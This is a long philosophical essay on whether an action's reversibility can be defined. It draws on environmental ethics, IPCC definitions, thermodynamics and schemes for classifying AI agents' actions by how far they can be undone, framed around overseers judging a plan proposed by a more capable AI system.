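# Whether reversibility is well-defined for plans that transform the world

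## What must be specified before an action can be called reversible?

An action is reversible, in the everyday sense, if someone can undo it. Ecologists, engineers, lawyers, economists and programmers all rely on the idea, because a mistake that people can undo calls for less caution than a permanent one. The idea matters most when people must decide on a plan without being able to judge where it will lead. Suppose that an AI system more capable than its overseers proposes a forty-year programme for rebuilding a country's farms, rivers and power supply. The overseers can read the plan, but they cannot tell whether they would want the country it would produce. They might decide to accept the plan only if it can be undone. This seems to require much less knowledge than approving the plan on its merits, because the overseers need to know only that they could undo the result, not that it would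 be good.

Holmes Rolston's *Just environmental business* (1984) gives an early form of the rule in environmental ethics, a "reversibility maxim" that is one of ten maxims for business he drew from a naturalistic environmental ethic. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version from one of his later books, which says people should not disturb an ecosystem so that they "cannot, if we later wish, put it back as it was". The maxim is clear enough in easy cases, but harder ones require definitions of most of its terms, which it does not supply. "As it was" could mean with the same species or the same trees, "later" could mean next spring or in three centuries, and "we" could mean the firm, the state or the villagers downstream, who do not own the same machinery.

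### The basic terms

Suppose a company drains a marsh to grow wheat. A *state* is a description of the world, or the part of it under study, at one moment. A *microstate* is a description that gives every physical detail, down to the molecules. Nobody has ever described a marsh that fully. A warden records the water level, the plant species and the number of breeding herons, and treats two marshes as the same if they match on that list, even though they contain different frogs. The list serves as a *coarse-graining*, a rule that sorts states into groups and ignores the differences within each group. Each group of microstates is a *macrostate*.

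A *baseline* is the state, or the course of events, with which one compares the result of an action. The obvious baseline for the marsh is its state on the day before the diggers came. Another is what would have happened if the company had stayed away. Perhaps the marsh was silting up and would have become woodland by now. Restoring the open water would then count as a reversal under the first baseline, but as a new intervention under the second. AI researchers have faced the same choice when training simple agents to avoid side effects.

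An *option* is something that a person or group could still do or bring about. Draining a marsh takes away the option of cutting reeds there and adds the option of growing wheat. In these terms, an action is reversible if it leaves the old options within reach.

Much of the technical work on the subject uses a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of decisions that an agent takes one after another. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a numerical score of how well the agent is doing. Reversibility is easy to define in such a model by whether the agent can get back after the action, how likely it is to succeed, and how many steps it needs. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, has an even simpler definition. As *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026)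 summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition is exact because the modeller has already listed the possible states. Anyone applying it to a marsh still has to make the hard decisions about what to put on that list.

### Five slots

A complete claim that an action is reversible specifies who can reverse it, what baseline the result is compared with, how much the result may differ from that baseline, how long the reversal may take, and what resources it may use.

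Let *d*(*s*, *b*) be the distance between a state *s* and the baseline *b*, counting only the differences that the chosen coarse-graining keeps. The action is reversible for an actor *X* if *X* has an available course of action that achieves *d*(*s*, *b*) ≤ *ε* by time *T*, using no more than *C* in resources. If the outcome is uncertain, the definition must also include a required probability of success. This can be treated as part of the tolerance, since it sets the acceptable risk of failure.

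The company's statement "we can restore the marsh" might then become "we can return the water level and nine-tenths of the plant species to their state on the day before the digging, within fifteen years and for twenty million euros." A neighbour who calls the drainage irreversible may mean that he cannot bring the herons back in his lifetime with the money he has. Both claims can be true. The company and the neighbour disagree about which one matters, and a survey of the marsh cannot settle that.

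Four of the slots can be loosened or tightened. A true claim of reversibility stays true if the tolerance is looser, the deadline later, the budget larger, or the actor replaced by one who can do everything the first could and more. If all four are loose enough, nearly every action is reversible, and if they are tight enough, none is. In *Irreversible Social Change*, a 2013 conference paper, Pols and Romijn first require a definition to avoid both extremes. It must not make every change irreversible on the grounds that time never runs backwards, or every change reversible on the grounds that unlimited time, energy and resources could put anything right. The fifth slot, the baseline, cannot be loosened or tightened. Changing it can make a true claim false or a false one true, and the only way to find out is to repeat the comparison.

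### Definitions in use

Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend heavily on the time scale used to judge recovery. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed that time scale between its Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports (AR5 and AR6). Buhr and colleagues reproduce both glossary entries. In AR5, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery from it takes substantially longer than the system took to reach it. In AR6, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

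A change that takes 50 years to happen and 400 years to recover from is irreversible under AR5, because recovery takes eight times as long as the change did. Under AR6, the answer depends on the chosen time horizon. The change is irreversible with a horizon of 100 years but not with one of 1,000. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A change that takes 300 years to happen and 350 to recover from is reversible under AR5, because the two periods are nearly equal, but irreversible under AR6 with a 100-year horizon.

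AR5's test has the advantage of not depending on anyone's interests, since it only compares two measured durations. (The entry adds that the time scale of interest is centuries to millennia, but the comparison doesn't use it.) The disadvantage is that the result may have little to do with why anyone asked. If a coastline takes 300 years to disappear and 350 years to return, the similarity of those durations will be little comfort to the people who lose it. AR6 ties the word to a period that matters to somebody, so somebody has to choose the period.

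According to Buhr and colleagues, two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000. Under the AR6 definition, the 400-year recovery is irreversible on the political horizon and reversible on the ethical one. People usually urge a longer horizon out of concern for future generations, yet it makes fewer changes count as irreversible. In this case, the change would count as reversible even though a dozen or so generations would live through the damage before it healed. Using a single "time scale of interest" can blur the difference between a deadline for recovery and the period over which to count harms.

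Both glossary entries count only recovery "due to natural processes", and by design they specify no actor. If engineers could repair some damage in ten years but nature would need a thousand, the damage is still irreversible on a horizon of a century. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) use a different definition, which Buhr and colleagues also reproduce. They study overshoot, in which people emit too much carbon dioxide and later remove the excess. They call an aspect of the climate reversible if, after the removal, its average state falls within the natural variability of a reference run that had no overshoot and ended with the same cumulative emissions. The baseline is therefore an alternative history rather than the past, human beings do the reversing, and the tolerance comes from the climate's own fluctuations. Taking the tolerance from the system itself is appealing because it can be measured,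 but it presupposes a decision that nobody needs to care about differences smaller than the ordinary fluctuations.

Most articles that discuss the reversibility of human-caused environmental change do not define the term. Buhr and colleagues screened 996 articles in full text and selected 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part. Only 23 of the 91 define the term, though more than half use it as a key analytical criterion or category, and 18.7% specify its time scale unclearly or not at all. The search covered only words beginning "reversib-" or "irreversib-", so it could miss papers that use "recoverability" instead, and the review left out work on combined social and ecological systems. Specialists may understand one another through a shared, unwritten definition, but without a written one, an outside reader, such as a minister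 allocating a budget, cannot tell which question an author has answered.

The reviewers also found two senses of the word. In the relative sense, an irreversible change cannot be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, but might be over a longer one. In the categorical sense, it can never be reversed, as with extinction. But some people claim that "de-extinction" techniques could bring species back, so what counts as irreversible in this sense depends partly on which technologies people develop.

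Pols and Romijn's most important finding for the question of definition is that "irreversible", in this literature, both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such words thick concepts. A standard example is "cruel", which describes what a person did and also condemns it. In thermodynamics, by contrast, irreversibility is a neutral property of ordinary large-scale processes. An ecologist who calls the loss of a reef irreversible usually also conveys that the loss is bad and that somebody should have prevented it. But an irreversible change need not be bad. Pols and Romijn point out that an education may change a person permanently and be a benefit. They therefore define irreversible change first and irreversible harm separately, as an irreversible change with at least one effect that the affected party has reason to consider harmful. This keeps the judgment that a change is bad out of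 the definition of change, but not necessarily all values, as the rest of their definition shows.

### Reversible for whom?

The rule "accept the plan only if it can be undone" is in the passive voice, and the grammar hides the person who does the undoing. On the account that Pols and Romijn give, a change is only ever irreversible *for a party X*, where X may be one person, a village or the whole of humanity. Three conditions must hold together:

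- The effects can be expected to last for X's lifetime or longer.
- X lacks the capacities and resources to undo them, and cannot acquire them.
- The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to consider impossible to substitute, or the creation of something that X has reason to consider without functional equivalent.

A new law may be irreversible for a citizen and reversible for the government that passed it. When the government of Tanzania leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change may have been temporary for the country, but the farmers who had worked that land would be dead before the leases ended. Under one proposal, a change is universally irreversible if not even all of humanity could reverse it, as when the last speaker of a language dies, and locally irreversible if only some group cannot reverse it. The same proposal recommends that policy-makers treat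 a locally irreversible change like any other permanent change.

The third condition involves values, because the tolerance depends on whether people value a thing for what it does or for being that particular thing. If a storm destroys a footbridge that people used only for crossing a river, another bridge will do. But if someone pulled down the Eiffel Tower and rebuilt it to the millimetre, many people would say that the original was gone. A substitute is different from compensation. In an example that Pols and Romijn take from the political theorist Mathew Humphrey, bread may compensate a person for the loss of a glass of water, but it does not quench thirst.

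One can object that "X's lifetime" is a poor measure for parties with no natural span, such as a state or a culture, because nobody knows in advance whether they will last for decades or for millennia. The measure also makes the same lease irreversible for a farmer of sixty, and perhaps for one of twenty, but not for a family counted as a single party across generations. The core of the account still holds if a different deadline is chosen. The ability to undo something differs from party to party, so any definition that leaves the party out implicitly assumes one. This matters in practice for the overseers of the forty-year programme. If only the AI system that designed the programme could undo it, the programme is reversible for whoever controls that system, and for the overseers only as long as they do.

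The definitions so far fill the slots as follows.

| Definition | Tolerance | Baseline | Actor | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, AR5 | not stated | state before the disturbance | nobody (natural recovery) | about as long as the change took | not stated |
| IPCC, AR6 | not stated | state before the disturbance | nobody (natural recovery) | time scale of interest | not stated |
| Schwinger and colleagues | natural variability | run without overshoot | people removing carbon dioxide | not stated | not stated |
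| Pols and Romijn | a substitute that X has reason to accept | status quo | party X | X's lifetime | what X has or can acquire |
| Classical planning | none, within the model | state before the action | the planning agent | no limit | no limit |

### Software, and the actions of AI agents

Computers are the only setting in which people routinely undo things exactly. A snapshot is a copy of a file, a database or a whole disk saved at one moment. The restored state counts as "the same state" if it matches the snapshot, even if things the snapshot leaves out have changed.

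Even here, someone has to decide which differences to ignore. In the company preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested undo procedures on text files, the version-control program Git and the database program SQLite. For Git, they compared the position of the current branch, the changes staged for the next commit, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge, but ignored internal logs and timestamps. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows but not the layout of the file on disk. When they undid a commit that completed a merge, the documented command restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the merge markers. If they had not included the markers in the comparison, the test would have counted as a perfect restoration.

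An exact restoration can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited another paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the whole file from the snapshot. In all four versions of the test, this brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. A procedure that compared the three versions and merged them removed only the agent's edit, but it did not act when the two edits fell on the same line. In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state but destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. These small, purpose-built tests do not measure how often such losses happen in real use, but they show that restoring the original state can be the wrong goal once other people have built on the change. In a country forty years into a programme, people would have built a great deal on it.

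Several groups in 2026 proposed classifying the actions of AI agents (language models that operate software tools) by what recovery is possible afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. R0 actions change nothing outside the agent. R1 actions allow exact restoration. R2 actions can be followed by a further step, requiring known and limited effort, that reaches a state the agent's principal accepts as equivalent. Recovery from R3 actions needs a human, an outside process or effort without a known limit. R4 actions allow no recovery. The suggested policy ranges from letting the agent act alone at R0 to always requiring authorisation at R4.

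R1 requires three conditions: a full record of the prior state exists, the agent's principal can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public message fails the last condition. The agent can delete it, and every file on the server may then match the snapshot taken before it was sent, but the people who read it still know what it said, and the snapshot never included their knowledge. If the description of the state includes what people know, no backup can restore it, so disclosure goes into R4 however easy deletion is.

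People who apply the classes can disagree because they fill the slots differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This is a weak test of agreement, since Sufi was a co-author and mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches. The reasons for the mismatches are more instructive than the rate, and they included different assumptions about whether outsiders would observe the action (what the state includes) and who could carry out the recovery (who the actor is).

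Kang and colleagues replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. A human curator records in advance which action undoes which, and how much each remedy loses. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a partial remedy such as cancelling a booking for a fee scores less, and an action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0. The version they tested blocks any step that scores below 0.80. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible action gives the whole sequence a score of 0. This is a sensible guard against one fatal step, but it ignores accumulated losses. A hundred cancellations that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together, though the customer has paid a hundred fees. For plans on the scale of a country, small losses that add up may be a more common danger than a single irreversible step.

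The schemes also disagree about particular cases. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into idempotent (by which they mean that the action leaves the outside world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to an outsider as irreversible. The difference comes from the definitions. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if a further step leaves the world acceptable under the user's revised instructions, so the user's wishes set the tolerance. A correction is enough for a user who gave the wrong date for a meeting, but it does not help one who did not want the recipient to know about the meeting.

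## Is every physical action irreversible?

Each definition in use ignores some differences between the restored state and the baseline. A definition that ignored none would require an undone action to leave no physical trace anywhere, and there is a good case that no action meets this standard. If so, the rule "accept the plan only if it can be undone", read this strictly, excludes every plan.

### Running backwards and getting back

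One might object that physics is reversible. If two billiard balls collide without friction, a film of the collision obeys Newton's laws whether it is played forwards or backwards. Physicists call a theory time-symmetric if, for every process it allows, it also allows one that goes through the same states in the opposite order with the motions reversed.

In *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Jos Uffink distinguishes this property from what he calls recoverability. Let *s* be the state of a system and *Z* the state of its surroundings. A process that takes (*s*₁, *Z*₁) to (*s*₂, *Z*₂) is recoverable if some other process can take (*s*₂, *Z*₂) back to (*s*₁, *Z*₁). The second process doesn't have to retrace the steps of the first, but it must restore everything, including any auxiliary devices used along the way. Cooling the soup back down in a refrigerator doesn't recover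 the initial state, because the refrigerator warms the kitchen.

Neither recoverability nor time-reversal symmetry implies the other. A quantity that repeatedly rises slowly and drops quickly keeps returning to its old value, although a film of it looks different in reverse. Conversely, a theory may allow both a process and its time reverse even though neither ever leads back to its own starting point. Overseers who want to undo a plan need to be able to recover the earlier state. Uffink remarks that a theory permitting a return to youth would be poor comfort to people who want to see ageing undone in the actual world.

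### A gas that doubles its volume

A box in a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C) has a partition down the middle. The left half holds one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and the right half is empty. When someone pulls out the partition, the gas fills the box.

The laws of motion allow all the molecules to return to the left. Once the gas has spread out, each molecule has an even chance of being there at any moment, so if the molecules move independently, the chance of finding all *N* there at once is 2⁻ᴺ. For ten molecules that is one in 1,024, and an observer who waited long enough would see it happen. For a hundred it is about one in 10³⁰, and for a mole it is one in a number with roughly 1.8 × 10²³ digits.

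Entropy expresses the same fact on a more convenient scale. The entropy of a macrostate is Boltzmann's constant *k* (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, or J/K) times the natural logarithm of its number of microstates. Doubling the volume gives each molecule twice as many places to be, which multiplies the number of microstates by 2ᴺ, so the entropy rises by *Nk* ln 2, or about 5.8 J/K.

Someone can push the gas back with a piston, but at a steady 300 K this takes at least 1,730 joules of work, enough to lift a 60-kilogram adult nearly three metres. The gas passes that energy to the room as heat, raising the room's entropy by at least 1,730 ÷ 300, which is again 5.8 J/K. The gas is back in its original state, but the room is slightly warmer. The source of the work, perhaps a battery, has also run down, and recharging it would run down something else.

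The loss occurred when the gas expanded into empty space without doing any work. If it had pushed a piston very slowly, drawing heat from the room, it could have delivered almost 1,730 joules to a raised weight, and the falling weight could have driven the piston almost all the way back. Rudolf Clausius, who introduced the concept of entropy, observed that a driving force must always slightly exceed the resistance, so a perfectly reversible change is a limit that can be approached but never reached. Max Planck later held that every natural process raises the total entropy of everything involved, with constant entropy as the limiting case, and he called the increase a "universal measure of irreversibility".

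Uffink doubts that anyone has established irreversibility for all of nature. Classical thermodynamics defines entropy for systems in equilibrium. Clausius's extension to other processes assumes that some reversible path always leads back to the start, which is far from obvious for anything much more complicated than an ideal gas. When Clausius turned his papers into a book in 1876, he left out every reference to the entropy of the universe. Uffink concludes that the second law of thermodynamics has nothing to do with the direction of time. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes another possible source of irreversibility in thermodynamics, the principle that systems out of equilibrium move towards it. However, that principle concerns which sequences of states a theory allows and does not settle which changes someone can undo.

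"Every physical action is irreversible" is therefore better regarded as a very well supported generalisation than as a theorem. It requires only the premise that people and machines always burn fuel, rub surfaces together or warm the air when they act, not Planck's claim about the whole of nature. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which at room temperature produces 5.8 J/K of entropy every 17 seconds.

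Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that an isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a finite space, will from almost any starting state eventually return as close to that state as one likes. So the gas will go back by itself, but nobody could bring the return about or make it last. Even if a gas of only a hundred molecules took up a fresh arrangement a billion times a second, all of them would typically gather on the left only once in about 40 trillion years. And if the whole world returned to its earlier state, the overseers would too, so they would not remember why they had wanted to go back.

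### Storms and descendants

Besides entropy, chaos also makes actions hard to reverse. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two states that start very close together move apart roughly exponentially, until the difference is about as large as the system permits. If a slight disturbance to the air doubled every two days, for example, it would grow about a millionfold in forty days unless something limited it first. Someone who lights a bonfire cannot restore next month's weather to what it would have been by putting the fire out. They would have to cancel the disturbance in all the air it had reached, and any error in the cancelling would also start to double.

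In a related debate about ethics, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, call chaos theory a red herring. Non-chaotic systems can also depend sensitively on how they start. Chaotic systems also tend to be disordered in detail but orderly on a large scale, which can make them more robust to small disturbances than linear systems. The bonfire may change the date of a November storm without making Novembers stormier. Chaos is thus a strong reason to call the bonfire irreversible if the description of the world includes individual storms, but a weak one if it includes only the climate.

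MacAskill and Mogensen argue instead that actions have large and lasting effects through human reproduction. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays or speeds up other travellers. If one of them was going to conceive a child that day, a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The different child then changes the timing of other people's lives and has children who do the same. Not every drive changes a conception directly. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably changed one if it alters the timing of 700,000 days of people's lives. This estimate looks cautious, because they assume one child per person and a life lasts some 28,000 days, so 700,000 days should contain about 25 conceptions.

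No later action can reverse a change in which child is conceived. Nobody knows who the other child would have been, and nobody can bring that egg and sperm together afterwards. Killing the person who exists instead would be murder and would not bring the other child into existence.

The philosopher James Lenman used the same mechanism in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He argued that people have no idea what most of the consequences of their acts will be. In an example that Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim around 100 BC, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

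Shiller doubts that the effects of such acts stay large. If the world contains enough genuinely random events, each of the bandit's choices left open an enormous collection of possible futures, and the two collections probably held much the same proportion of wars and genocides. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle does not change anyone's chance of drawing it afterwards. To measure the difference an act makes, Shiller sorts possible futures into groups, adds up the size of the change in each group's probability, and halves the sum. A coin toss that gives heads 60% of the time differs from a fair toss by 0.1. The result depends on how the futures are grouped. An act that moves billions of tons of dust may score high if the groups differ in where the dust lies, but close to zero if they differ only in who governs.

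The argument is conditional, since nobody knows whether the required kind of randomness exists. Even if it does, small acts still change which particular people exist in the future, though not its broad pattern. A simpler response is to stop counting remote descendants as effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* point out that people often treat a causal chain as broken when somebody else's voluntary act or a coincidence intervenes. This may be a sound way to assign blame, but it does not help overseers who need to know what kind of country they could get back, whoever is at fault for the difference.

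### When every option fails

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches the same conclusion without physics in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008): "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. A government can remove a highway that it built in May, but the land still had no other use that May. Sunstein infers that any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as doing exactly what it does at that particular time. Unlike the claim about the gas, which rests on evidence about what recovery requires, this one would hold even if every molecule were put back.

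All these arguments raise the same problem for the rule. Suppose the overseers are comparing the forty-year programme with a modest plan to repair some dams. On the strict reading, nobody can undo either plan. Rejecting both is also irreversible, because the years still pass, officials drive to work and people conceive different children. A test that every option fails gives the overseers no reason to choose one over another. If they rule out any option that fails, they must rule out every option, including rejecting both plans.

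MacAskill and Mogensen derive a similar absurdity for moral rules that count doing harm as worse than failing to help. Almost anything a person does will eventually cause some deaths and prevent others. If the deaths caused weigh more than the deaths prevented, people ought to do as little as possible. Doing nothing is still permissible under such rules, because they give less weight to harms that one merely allows. Strict reversibility rules out even doing nothing if the comparison is with the world as it was this morning. If the comparison is instead with what would happen if the overseers did nothing, then doing nothing passes, but every plan still fails.

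The argument is valid, but its weak point is that it demands perfect restoration, which hardly anyone means by undoing something. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he identifies what it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. A cut finger can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. Healing uses energy and produces entropy, so the injury is thermodynamically irreversible, but a doctor would call it reversible if the finger ends up working and feeling as it did before. In the economic sense, Sunstein explains, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot recover its cost, as when a firm buys computers that it could resell only at a loss.

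Anyone who argues from thermodynamics that the overseers should worry about a plan is therefore switching between two senses of "irreversible" partway through the argument. But distinguishing the senses does not yet give the overseers a test. They can set the thermodynamic sense aside only if they have another to replace it, and neither the doctor's sense nor the investor's was developed for plans that change rivers and farms.

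### Do degrees of irreversibility help?

The overseers might reply that they don't need a yes-or-no answer. Perhaps every action is irreversible, but some are more so than others, and they can prefer the plans that are less so. Sunstein similarly suggests that there may be a continuum rather than a sharp line, so that the question becomes how much it costs to reverse an effect. Physics seems to offer a scale that doesn't depend on human preferences, which is the amount of entropy an action creates.

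When an electric kettle heats a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C, the electricity brings in essentially no entropy, but each small quantity of heat adds entropy equal to that quantity divided by the water's absolute temperature at the time. Over the whole range, this adds up to 4,190 × ln(373 ÷ 293), or about 1,000 J/K. By the next morning the water is back at 20 °C and nobody could tell that it had been boiled, but the cooling has added about another 130 J/K.

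Suppose somebody erases the only copy of a one-gigabyte archive. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must pass at least *k* ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings. For the archive's eight billion bits, the minimum is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ J/K, less than the kettle's figure by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Real equipment produces far more entropy than the minimum, but not enough to correct the ranking. A drive that draws five watts for ten seconds while it overwrites the file produces about 0.17 J/K, still about 6,000 times less than the kettle.

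If the archive held the last recordings of a dead language, erasing it is about as final as anything people do, and boiling the water is about as trivial, yet boiling the water creates more entropy. Entropy also doesn't show whether a loss can be repaired. Erasing the archive creates the same entropy whether or not there is a second copy in the next building, but a clerk can restore it in minutes if the copy exists, and nobody can if it doesn't.

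One could object that even the only copy is not quite gone, because traces of it may survive in the motions of the molecules that the drive warmed. James Clerk Maxwell, whom Uffink quotes, thought that energy seems lost only to beings who can get hold of some forms of it and not others, and that the notion of dissipated energy would not occur to a being who could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. Planck strongly opposed this view, and Uffink reports that people generally consider it a drawback for the second law to depend on human skill. That may well be a drawback in a law of nature, but the overseers cannot avoid the dependence, because they want to know what they could restore with their own skills and equipment.

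Entropy would be an even worse guide on the scale of a country. In less than half an hour, a square metre of ground that absorbs 200 watts of sunlight creates as much entropy as the kettle, regardless of anyone's plans. Ranking plans by entropy would mostly mean ranking them by energy use, so keeping one aluminium smelter open would count for far more than the extinction of the herons.

Sunstein's own scale, the cost of reversal, does much better. The water returns to room temperature at no cost, and no sum of money brings back the archive. But even a correct ranking by cost would not settle how much caution a loss deserves, since a permanent loss can be as trivial as Sunstein's example of a wisdom tooth. He thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility mean one of two further things. One is that it is worth paying to stay flexible while knowledge improves, which suits climate change.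 The other is that what disappears is unique and that people do not value it on the same scale as money, which suits the extinction of a species. The concern for flexibility can be a reason against cutting emissions as well as for it, because the equipment required is itself an investment that nobody can fully recover.

Measuring reversibility by cost has a more basic problem, which the gas example already shows. Recompressing the gas takes 1,730 joules if only the gas has to return to its earlier state. If the room and the battery must return to theirs too, no amount of energy is enough, because using more energy creates more to restore. If everything must be restored, the cost of reversing any action is infinite, and all actions fall at the same point on the continuum. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier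 state, or if what can be done "is not enough", and he allows that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. A cost for reversing the forty-year programme would be meaningful only after someone had specified what would be enough.

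## Which differences may be ignored when something is put back?

Before the overseers of the forty-year programme can ask whether someone could undo it, they need a list of the differences that would not matter. They can write that list exactly as a coarse-graining *G*, which sorts states into groups. An action that takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′ is reversible relative to *G* if some later course of action leads from *s*′ to *s* or another state in the same group as *s*. The warden's marsh, for instance, need only regain its old water level, plant species and herons. The actor, the deadline and the budget still limit the available courses of action, and the baseline here is the starting state.

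Now suppose that the warden merges some groups, for example by dropping the plants from the list. This can make an irreversible action reversible, but it can never do the opposite. The proof takes two lines:

1. If an action is reversible relative to the old grouping, some course of action reaches a state *t* in the same old group as *s*.
2. Merging never splits a group, so *t* and *s* are still together in the new grouping, and the same course of action reverses the action there too.

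The result also holds when the outcome is uncertain, because the chance of landing in a group cannot fall when the group grows.

At one extreme, all states belong to a single group, so every action, even destroying the planet, can be reversed by doing nothing. At the other extreme, each microstate has its own group, which gives the strict standard that almost no action meets. Merging groups step by step from the strict end makes each irreversible action reversible at some point, and it stays reversible after that.

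Differences that nobody counts can still affect whether a reversal succeeds. Two marshes may match on everything in the warden's list of things to restore, although only one has seeds buried in its mud. If a company drains and refloods both, the plants may come back only in the one with seeds. The warden can leave seeds off the list, but whoever restores the marshes has to know about them.

### A bucket kicked into a pool

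In an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, the right grouping depends on something that inspecting the objects could not reveal. A robot must cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and its salts differ slightly from those in the pool. The fastest route is straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Could anyone undo that?

Suppose a robot empties a 10-litre bucket of water into a 50,000-litre pool. If people care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone had carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, reversal is possible but laborious, because somebody must know the original balance and adjust the new water to match. If the water came from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, she may care about those very molecules. Once the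 water has mixed, a fresh bucketful contains about two millilitres of the old water, spread evenly through the rest, and nobody can separate it out.

These three groupings are nested. Water with the same molecules has the same salts and, here, the same volume, so the kick becomes easier to reverse as the groups merge. The robot could learn what the salts are from a chemical analysis, but not whether a factory needs them or whether a widow is keeping the water.

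Armstrong argues that the cautious policy of always leaving the bucket alone would, if applied consistently, forbid everything. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, and for any action, some possible utility function gives a high score to exactly what the action destroys. One gives a high score to the present pattern of ripples on the pool, which wading would ruin, and another to the blades of grass on the path around it. A robot that must avoid large permanent losses under every possible utility function therefore cannot move, and it cannot safely stand still either, since some function gives a high score to its reaching the other side. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, for instance if the bucket holds only water and the robot is carrying a lifebelt to a drowning child. Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility needs some information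 about human preferences, though he thinks partial information is enough.

A softer rule would average over many utility functions instead of letting any single one block an action. The function that assigns high value to ripples would then hardly count, and the robot could move. But the widow's attachment to her bucket is just as unusual, so an average over every imaginable function would give it very little weight, and the robot would treat her bucket much like any other.

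### Why a medium level of detail does not help

A sensible level of detail seems to lie somewhere between tracking single molecules and treating all possible worlds as the same. One option is to keep large objects and ignore small ones. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, repeats an earlier argument against this. Suppose that an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly to one side, which in a billion years will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Compared with the mass displaced in that way, killing every human being is a trivial change. A coarse-graining that keeps only the positions of planets puts a populated Earth and an empty one in the same group, so killing everyone would count as no change and leave nothing to undo.

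Size may be the wrong measure of detail, but any other measure faces the difficulty that not all groupings can be ranked from fine to coarse. Two groupings can each separate things that the other puts together.

Suppose the marsh contains a colony of herons and a 3,000-year-old wooden trackway buried in the peat. Plan A would drain the marsh for ten years. The herons would return when the water did, but the trackway would have dried out and rotted. Plan B would run a busy road along the edge of the marsh. The herons would leave for good, but the trackway would lie undisturbed in the wet peat.

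| What the grouping keeps | Is plan A reversible? | Is plan B reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| the herons only | yes | no |
| the trackway only | no | yes |
| both | no | no |
| neither | yes | yes |

An ecologist might use the first grouping and an archaeologist the second. Neither can be made by merging groups in the other, so the two-line proof does not apply to them. They are also equally detailed, since each sorts the four possible outcomes (both features survive, only the herons, only the trackway, or neither) into two pairs, so an instruction to use medium detail doesn't determine which to use. Using more detail makes both plans irreversible, and using less makes both reversible. Either change ends the disagreement only by removing the difference between the plans, which is what the overseers wanted to know about.

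The example is not a special case. There are fifteen ways to sort four outcomes into groups, and seven of them have exactly two groups. Depending on which of those seven is used, both plans are reversible, neither is, only A is, or only B is. With ten outcomes there are 115,975 groupings. Counting the losses doesn't settle which plan is more reversible either. Each plan loses one feature out of two, but an ecologist who lists nesting herons and feeding herons separately would count plan B as losing two out of three.

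### When the past is part of the value

All these groupings are based on the present condition of things, and the widow might reject every one of them. If a chemist offered her ten litres of water physically identical to the bath water, down to the arrangement of the molecules, she could still object that her husband never sat in it.

In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot objects to promises to restore landscapes. He imagines a company that wants to clear sand dunes to mine rutile, a titanium ore, and offers to restore them afterwards. The company relies on what Elliot calls the restoration thesis, the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now. Elliot says such projects are notoriously poor at repairing the damage, but for the sake of argument he supposes that they succeed so well that no one could find a sign of the mine, even on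 close inspection.

His case rests on examples where a thing's origin affects its worth. A council wants to lay a sewer under a garden where a sculpture stands, too fragile to move. The engineer promises the owner an exact replica that no expert could tell from the original. The owner may think a replica better than nothing, but is very unlikely to accept it as full compensation. In another example, someone treasures a delicate carving until he learns that the carver made it from the bone of a person killed for the purpose. He then no longer values it as he did, although the carving itself has not changed.

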